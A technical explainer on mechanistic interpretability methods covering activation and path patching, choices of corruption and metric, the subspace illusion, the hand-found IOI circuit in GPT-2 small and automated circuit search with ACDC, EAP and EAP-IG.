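Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean value was necessary. If the same head's corrupted output lowers the clean logit difference from 3 to 2.4, its noising score is 0.6/6 = 0.1. This is well below the 0.25 from denoising, but both scores are correct because they measure different things.

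Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap with two imaginary circuits. In each, components A and B feed into a component C, and only C connects to the output. In the first circuit, C works only if both A and B do, while in the second it needs only one of them.

| Circuit | Denoising one part at a time finds | Noising one part at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

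In the AND circuit, restoring A alone doesn't restore C because B is still corrupted, whereas corrupting either one breaks C. In the OR circuit, restoring either one restores C, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. Real transformers contain both. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate. Redundant heads behave like an OR gate, as does self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one.

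Calling a component "sufficient" because denoising it restores the behavior can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron still depends on the earlier parts, because its clean value comes from a run in which they all worked. A successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places that the relevant information passes through, and may miss everything upstream.

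Readers comparing two papers' lists of heads may want to check which direction each paper patched in. Zhang and Nanda put clean activations into corrupted runs (denoising), while Wang and colleagues mostly put corrupted activations into clean runs.

### Path patching: testing one edge

Patching a head affects every component that reads from it, directly or indirectly. If head A and a later component B both matter, A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, but path patching can because it lets the change reach only one chosen receiver.

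Wang and colleagues patch the path from a sender head to a receiver in four runs. The first two record the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The third processes the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output in place and every other head frozen at its clean value, and the researcher saves the receiver's resulting input. The fourth processes the clean prompt with only the receiver's input replaced by the saved one, and the change in logit difference measures the path's effect. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, so researchers can test Q-, K- and V-composition separately on real prompts. It can also be the final residual stream, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits. Since the third run freezes only heads, an effect that travels through an MLP block still counts as direct.

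The same tool can test a hypothesis about many paths at once. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses it on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. Two of the heads appear to be induction heads, and the baseline hypothesis is that paths through them don't matter. Patching those paths changed the loss on a token by 0.70 on average, so the hypothesis fails badly.

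Some versions of path patching do not isolate an edge. The path scores in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) come from a version that lets the other components respond to the patch. They measure how much of one head's effect passes through another by any route, and the paper explicitly states that this does not establish direct communication between the two.

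### What to put in the component's place

The main advantage of replacing an activation with zeros or an average is that neither needs a second prompt. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting pair is available. Both replacements remove everything the component carried that varies between prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", that includes the language of the sentence, the landmark, and that the sentence is about a location. Using a value from a second prompt lets the researcher choose which of these to trace. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language and patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while whatever the two prompts share stays fixed.

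Instead of writing a second prompt, researchers can add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words in the first. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It takes less work than a token swap, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", which requires a matching sentence and a replacement with the same number of tokens.

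Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the original claim that factual recall happens in early-to-middle MLP layers. With token swaps, the peak was hardly visible. Across different window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swaps did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

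Patching a window of several layers together also inflates the measured effect, giving peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. A peak "at layer 16" therefore reflects a group of layers, and patching single layers showed only a weak peak.

A comparison of token swaps and noise on indirect object identification corrupted the second mention of the subject and counted a head as found if patching it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, token swaps found one of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and noise found none. Noise found both of the heads that work against the answer, while token swaps found one. Every head that token swaps found belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but no combination of method and metric came close to finding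 the whole circuit.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing information, and their evidence is fairly good. On clean prompts, the name movers' average attention weight on the right name is 0.58. Swapping tokens preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, while adding noise splits attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovers 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. They recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair exists, which seems right.

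The choice of which words to corrupt can matter more than the method of corrupting them. Almost every combination of method and metric detected all three name movers when the corrupted words were the subject's first mention and the indirect object, instead of the subject's second mention.

### How to measure the change

The logit difference is the usual metric because each component's output adds to it almost directly. But it can be misleading in denoising. The corrupted run gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely breaks the model, bringing the two logits closer together, lowers the wrong answer's logit and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

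Probability is easy to read, but it distorts effect sizes. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. Probability can also hide components that hurt performance. In Zhang and Nanda's swap experiment, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, so the experiment missed a head that clearly works against the answer but scored −0.022. The choice of metric also affects where facts seem to be located. With token swaps, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

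Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It detects deviations in either direction, but also variation unrelated to the task. All of these metrics take little compute once the runs are done, so there is little reason to report only one.

### What a positive result supports

A positive result means that the patched site carries some of the difference between these two prompts in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the site performs the task. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find where the model processes information about the two people, but it will miss any component that encodes that the answer should be a country, since this is true of both prompts. In the letter-counting prompts of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), such as one about the number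 of a's in "apple", changing the word traces different information from changing the letter.

Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about the prompt distribution also applies here, but within that distribution a well-controlled experiment can support a fairly specific claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied patterns of three arbitrary words, either A B A or A B B, that a model has to learn from examples in the prompt. With no examples, Gemma 2-2B completed a pattern as A B A 1% of the time. Patching in the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten A B A examples raised this to 56%. Patching random heads left it below 1%, and when the patch came from A B B examples, the same prompt produced B instead of A. The patched values therefore determined which rule the model followed. These heads are not the whole mechanism, because the search that selected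 them would miss components that serve both rules alike.

### States the model never produces

Even when the inserted value comes from a real prompt, patching may create a combination of activations that no text could cause, because a head's output from the Mary sentence now sits among activations from a different sentence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Sometimes these unnatural activations don't affect the rest of the model. At other times they activate a pathway that normal text does not, and the output seems to confirm the hypothesis being tested.

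Patching a control site is a partial safeguard. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patching one token position restored 24.3% of a model's stated confidence. Patching the next position restored none, though it moved the activations about as far from normal. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but the effect could still be specific to the site and play no part in normal processing.

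### The subspace illusion

This last possibility is most serious when a researcher patches only part of a component's activation, such as one direction in it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it arises in a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

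Now patch from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit entirely. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds that multiple of $v$:

$$(1,0,1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5 .$$

The variation in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant one, which produces the same output we would expect if $v$ carried the input. Patching all three units also gives 5, but patching only the first two gives 1.

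In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names in IOI sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the intended output. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference, so at 100% the two names have equal logits. In the MLP block of layer 8, patching along the learned direction scored 46.7%, while patching the whole block scored −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the score fell to 13.5%. Under the same test, the score of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

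Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations and that the proposed test would also rule out good directions. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which carries the input to the output. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the output drops only because the shortened direction is not rescaled to unit length, as patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the toy network cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say that the toy network's division into working, dormant and disconnected directions is artificial, since rotating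 the hidden units swaps these roles.

Wu and colleagues also note that the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage score can reach 50% when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but the average logit difference here starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is substantial. The two sides hardly disagree about the model itself, since neither thinks that this MLP block carries much information about name order. Wu and colleagues' stronger objection concerns a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the later conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

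In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how far the effect of patching a learned direction exceeds that of patching the whole state at the same site, a more useful question than whether to call the effect an illusion. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose the prompts differ by $(1,0)$ and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state then does nothing, but patching along the diagonal between the two axes has an effect of 1/2, which is the illusion in two dimensions. Training a direction to have a larger effect will tend to produce such cases. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, all of the 46.7% in the MLP block is excess. Even the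 better direction in the residual stream has some excess, since patching the whole stream scored less, at 123.6%.

Most circuit searches patch whole heads and MLP blocks, which avoids this problem but can still create unnatural combinations of components. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted extra pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention put the model in an unusual state. Distance from natural activations at the patched site did not help identify the false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. A better test was to hold later neurons within their range on normal prompts with the same answer and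 see whether the effect survived.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal. The first result suggests that out-of-range neurons are rarely a problem for ordinary patching in small models, but the test largely misses cases where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is new.

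## A circuit found by hand: completing a sentence with the right name

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, so they had some idea in advance of what a mechanism might look like. Starting at the output, they looked for the heads that affect it directly, then for the heads that affect those, and continued back to the first layers.

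### The sentences and the comparison

Each of the fifteen templates comes in two versions, one with the indirect object named first ("When Mary and John went…, John gave") and one with it second ("When John and Mary went…, John gave"). The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. In two of the templates, the pair have a long argument and afterwards John "said to" Mary, instead of giving her something.

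For path patching, Wang and colleagues took a head's value from one of the corrupted sentences with three unrelated names and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs. For ablation, they used a head's average value over many such sentences, computed separately for each template because the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another.

The metric is also an average, which hides some failures. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one of the two orders and found that it regularly gets some names wrong, including "Lisa".

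### Backwards from the output

In the notation that follows, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from zero.

The first patch covered the direct path from each head to the logits at the last token, "to". Corrupting this path for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. Wang and colleagues called them name movers and used the weights to check whether they copy names. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

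Applying the same patch to heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the score of whatever they attend to. Their copying score is 98% when the sign of the OV matrix is flipped. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token the model is about to repeat.

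The name movers' preference for "Mary" over "John" probably comes from their queries, because the key at "Mary" is computed before the second "John" appears and can't reflect which name will repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths into those queries and found that four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had the largest effects. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John". Corrupting what they send to the name movers shifts the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They are called S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject (S), "John".

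They might be sending the name to avoid, the place to avoid, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reverses the information about place while the repeated name stays the same, and substituting random names in the same places removes the information about the name. Across six combinations, the resulting logit difference was close to

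$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a name signal that is intact, random or reversed. So position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the measured value was −3.16, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" but hardly attend to it, so another head must have written that position at the second "John". Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues named them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as an induction head would. Changing only the position information in the outputs of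 these two groups produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%. The S-inhibition heads can presumably read the name directly from the second "John". Patching the paths into their keys revealed three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, with less clear attention patterns.

An induction head needs an earlier head to record which token came before. Wang and colleagues found two such earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11, by patching the paths into the induction heads' keys at "went". This is K-composition in a model with MLP blocks and normalisation. On random tokens repeated once, the same two heads attended to the previous token more than any others in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. The induction heads have an unusual role in this circuit, because their output serves as a pointer to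 the first "John" instead of helping to predict "went" after the second. Wang and colleagues did not work out how that pointer is made.

Finally, they ablated all three name movers to see whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the first patch with the name movers ablated, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight strongest that had no other role and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four are a mixed group, one of which attends to the second "John" and writes against that name. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that backups can outrank the heads they replace, which complicates any search that scores components separately.

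### The algorithm, run forwards

In words, the algorithm is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The names in the example are Mary, John and John, so it discards "John" and answers "Mary". The 26 heads carry this out as follows:

| Class and heads | Works at | Reads | Writes | Path patched to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | The first "John" | That "John" came just before | Into the induction heads' keys |
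| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | The first "John" | That the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred | Into the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys) |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | "went", marked as following "John" | The same signal by another route | Into the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | The second "John" | Which name and place to avoid | Into the name movers' queries |
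| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" | To the logits |
| Negative name mover: 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" | To the logits |
| Backup name mover: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies, mostly names | Mostly a higher score for "Mary", once the name movers are gone | To the logits, after ablating the name movers |

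Each head matters only at certain positions, so the circuit uses just 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position.

### The three original tests

In the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because one row of an appendix table gives 2.62, or 74%, for what should be the same intact circuit. Conmy and colleagues got 3.24 against the model's 4.11, or 79%, using an edge-level version of the circuit and a single template.

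Faithfulness also can't justify the circuit's size. A 13-head circuit without the negative name movers, the backup name movers or the less distinct heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

Completeness addresses this problem. Suppose a model computes the answer twice, by two separate routes, and a researcher finds only one. That route alone is perfectly faithful. But if one removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works. So for any set of heads $K$ inside the circuit $C$, the gap

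$$\big|\,F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small, where $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the average logit difference. There are far too many sets to try them all. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, the gaps were small, whereas the 13-head circuit clearly failed. Then Wang and colleagues searched greedily for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09. By coincidence, this is also 87% of the original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common. On this hardest test, the two circuits did about equally badly.

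The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head, the researcher must find a set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head after $K$ changes the logit difference. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original value. The test is lenient because the researcher picks $K$ separately for each head. For 9.0 and 11.9, the chosen set included all the other name movers and the negative heads, and the logit difference changed from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also accepts changes in either direction. Removing 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence for including 9.6 even though that head is supposed to raise the logit difference.

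The tests support the main route from the repeated name to the name movers quite well, but they support the exact list of 26 attention heads much less strongly.

### What the study left open

Every test of the circuit left the MLP blocks running, and the study did not establish what they contribute. When all the MLP blocks after the first were ablated together, the logit difference was −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name, but ablating any one of them had little effect.

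The explanation also fell short on sentences outside the templates. The algorithm doesn't determine an answer if both names occur twice, so Wang and colleagues constructed harder prompts by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The algorithm correctly predicted where the model would get worse, but it does not explain why the model still chose "Mary" in about three-quarters of cases. There are also signs that the circuit is incomplete within the templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's and found that they often involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace.

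Wang and colleagues relied on their own judgement at many points, most visibly in deciding which heads to include in the circuit. They set the cut-off for backup name movers at a direct effect of 2%, which they call arbitrary. An earlier workshop version of their paper counts 28 heads in seven classes, while the later version counts 26 heads. They also skipped some checks for lack of time, including one of whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens.

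### How the circuit became an answer key

Testing an automatic search requires knowing which components it should find, and nobody knows this for a trained language model. The IOI circuit was the nearest substitute because it had a named role for each head, in a small model that anyone can run. Seth and colleagues call IOI the most-replicated task in the field and compare the output of six search algorithms with its head classes. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which presents a new search method, reports the percentage of the circuit's nodes that each method recovers and calls the circuit "ground-truth".

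Conmy and colleagues had set the pattern in 2023 by treating the search as a classification problem, in which a good algorithm finds many of the edges in the published circuit and few others. To turn the published diagram of head classes into a list of edges, they connected every head in one class to every head in another wherever the diagram has an arrow between the two, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. The result has 1,041 edges, most of which no one had tested individually. They acknowledge that the human circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. When their algorithm returned heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11, these counted as errors, though they could equally have been missing from the published circuit.

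There is now good evidence that the published circuit, used as the answer key, omits working parts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the rare sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The published circuit gave the same wrong answer on only 14.2% of them. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1%, and barely worsened results on the sentences the model gets right. An algorithm that found those parts would score lower when graded against the published circuit. The MLP blocks cause a similar difficulty. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) leaves them out when it compares its circuits with the published one, and calls the comparison "likely somewhat flawed" because their role is ambiguous.

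Which heads belong in the circuit also depends on the question being asked. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads at the last token whose values, swapped in from another prompt, are enough to control the answer. At its main threshold, the set is three of the four S-inhibition heads and no name movers. Wang and colleagues were tracing the whole route to the answer, so the two results are compatible, but a search that returned only those three heads would score badly against their 26-head circuit.

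An automated method's agreement with the hand-found circuit is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Wang and colleagues found the circuit's attention heads by patching between ordinary and three-name sentences and measuring the logit difference. An algorithm that automates the same comparison should find many of the same heads, even if the comparison misses some of what the model does.

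The published circuit is more useful as a source of predictions fixed in advance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a proposed law about how heads respond to an intervention in layer 9. The law predicts an effect for the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 and none for the ten in layer 8 and earlier. The list of heads existed before the law did, so nobody could have chosen the heads to suit the result.

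A newer problem is that language models used for interpretability research may have been trained on the published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the heads of a known circuit and explains what each one does. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed its heads by layer and number without running any experiments. It named all four S-inhibition heads correctly, but two of the five duplicate-token heads it listed were wrong. The agent's accuracy fell when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of its experimental results, so it was relying at least partly on them. With milder scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed, and they could not tell whether it was working out the answers despite the noise or recalling published ones.

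## Scoring every connection automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output, deciding at each stage which heads mattered enough to follow. Conmy and colleagues automated this process in ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) by using a fixed rule to make that decision. ACDC is slow because it tests every edge with a separate run of the model. Most later methods estimate the same effects from a handful of runs.

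### ACDC: delete an edge and see what changes

ACDC needs a computational graph, matched clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. It then starts from the full graph and prunes it:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the output and working back towards the embedding.
2. Pick one edge into that node and run the clean prompts with the sender's corrupted value on that edge. Every edge deleted earlier carries its corrupted value too.
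3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's next-token distribution and the one this run produces. If the deletion raises the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for what is left of the graph, ACDC deletes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau .$$

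A head can send its clean output to one later component and its corrupted output to another, as in path patching. Working backwards also removes whole branches. Once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the model's output, so its incoming edges are removed too.

The threshold τ limits how much divergence each deletion can add, but not the total. A thousand deletions that each add 0.001 produce a divergence of 1, so a small τ doesn't guarantee that the finished circuit behaves like the model.

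The best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that an earlier team had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

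### How much the settings matter

The Greater-Than run did not use KL divergence. It used the task's own metric, the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, with τ = 0.01585. This matters because Conmy and colleagues also tested each setting over a range of thresholds, scoring how well it separated the edges of the published circuit from all the others. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5:

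| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

The 68 edges therefore come from one good threshold in a setting that did badly overall. (The scores are somewhat harsh, because they assume the worst about thresholds between those tested. A score below 0.5 need not mean that the method did worse than guessing.)

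Logit difference works poorly as a metric for ACDC on IOI because ACDC deletes any edge whose removal improves the metric. As a result, ACDC never recovered the negative heads, which work against the right answer, at any threshold. Some of the recovered IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Such a circuit scores higher than the model and is a poor description of it. Conmy and colleagues also tried an early version of ACDC that matched the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but the results were unstable and depended more on the order of the edges. KL divergence did recover the negative heads, but only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that nobody had described.

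The docstring task shows how the threshold τ affects the circuit ACDC finds. In this task, a four-layer model without MLP blocks has to complete the documentation of a Python function with the right argument name. With KL divergence and τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges, and the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges, which closely resemble the 37 in the circuit drawn from a manual analysis. But closely matching the manual circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit can do the task. The mean logit difference was −1.7 for the 34-edge circuit and −1.6 for the manual one, so on average both gave a wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

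Researchers also can't tune the settings on a model whose circuit is known and then use them on other models. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted values. On IOI, zeros worked much worse than corrupted values.

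Conmy and colleagues also tested whether the search finds circuits in networks that have none. They scrambled the weights of a two-layer model that performs induction, then searched it for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's output. All the methods they tested did much better on the intact model, so the searches do detect real structure. Two rival methods, one that learns which components to keep and one that ranks them by gradients, still made some progress on the scrambled model when they replaced removed activations with zeros. This suggests that they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

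ACDC has also produced a new result. Mathwin and colleagues applied it to sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he", and used corrupted prompts that began "That person". In the circuit it returned, heads 4.3 and 6.0 read the name, MLP block 7 processes the result at the word "is", and heads 9.7 and 10.9 carry it to the end of the sentence. Few people would have looked at "is", because the word doesn't indicate gender. They then confirmed in ordinary runs that the first pair of heads attends to the name and the second pair to "is". ACDC is probably best used this way, to propose a route that people then test by other means.

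The IOI run with nine heads took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, using 50 prompts and a coarse graph that does not separate a head's query, key and value inputs. On the finer graph, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. These times are tolerable for GPT-2 small, but *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B and more than 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing every edge in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts would take more than 150 million forward passes.

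### Edge attribution patching

Calculus offers a way round this. Let sender $u$ have output $a_u$ on the clean prompt and $a_u'$ on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to receiver $v$ changes what $v$ reads by $a_u' - a_u$. For a small change, the metric $M$ moves by approximately the change times the slope:

$$\Delta M \;\approx\; (a_u' - a_u)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}},$$

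where $x_v$ is the input to $v$. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and edge attribution patching (EAP) uses it as the edge's attribution score. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced EAP in 2023, in a paper whose title states its finding: *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

This method needs fewer passes because all edges share the same three passes for each prompt pair. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $a_u$, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every $a_u'$, and a backward pass gives the slope at every receiver. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product. For Llama-3.1-8B and 100 prompt pairs, 200 forward and 100 backward passes replace the 150 million forward passes.

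To turn the averaged scores into a circuit, researchers usually rank the edges by absolute value, because an edge that works against the answer is also part of the mechanism. They then remove any selected edge that does not lie on a path from the input to the output.

EAP makes two simplifications for speed. It assumes that the metric changes linearly with each edge's value, however much the two prompts differ. It also scores each edge with all the others at their clean values, whereas ACDC tests each edge with the edges it has already deleted still removed.

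### When the slope is zero

The straight-line assumption fails badly when a component has pushed something past the point where more of it makes a difference. Suppose the model's loss depends on one activation $a$ through

$$L(a) = \max(0,\,1-a),$$

with $a = 3$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. The loss is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, so the true effect of corrupting $a$ is 1. But at $a = 3$ the function is flat. Its slope is 0, so EAP scores the edge at (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and a connection that accounts for the entire loss drops out of the circuit.

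Moving the calculation to the other end doesn't help, because the slope at $a = 0$ is −1 and gives an estimate of 3. Averaging the slope along the way from one value to the other does help. The slope is −1 for the third of the path below $a = 1$ and 0 for the rest:

| Where the slope comes from | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The clean value, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The corrupted value, 0 | −1 | 3 |
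| Five points: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| The whole path from 0 to 3 | −1/3 | 1 |

This is the idea behind EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a prediction to its inputs. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the corrupted prompt with those of the clean one in $m$ steps, runs the model forwards and backwards at each step, and puts the average slope into the EAP formula. Sun uses five steps because Hanna and colleagues found that five work well in practice. In the example, five points give 0.6 instead of 1, so a small number of steps is less reliable when the bend is sharper.

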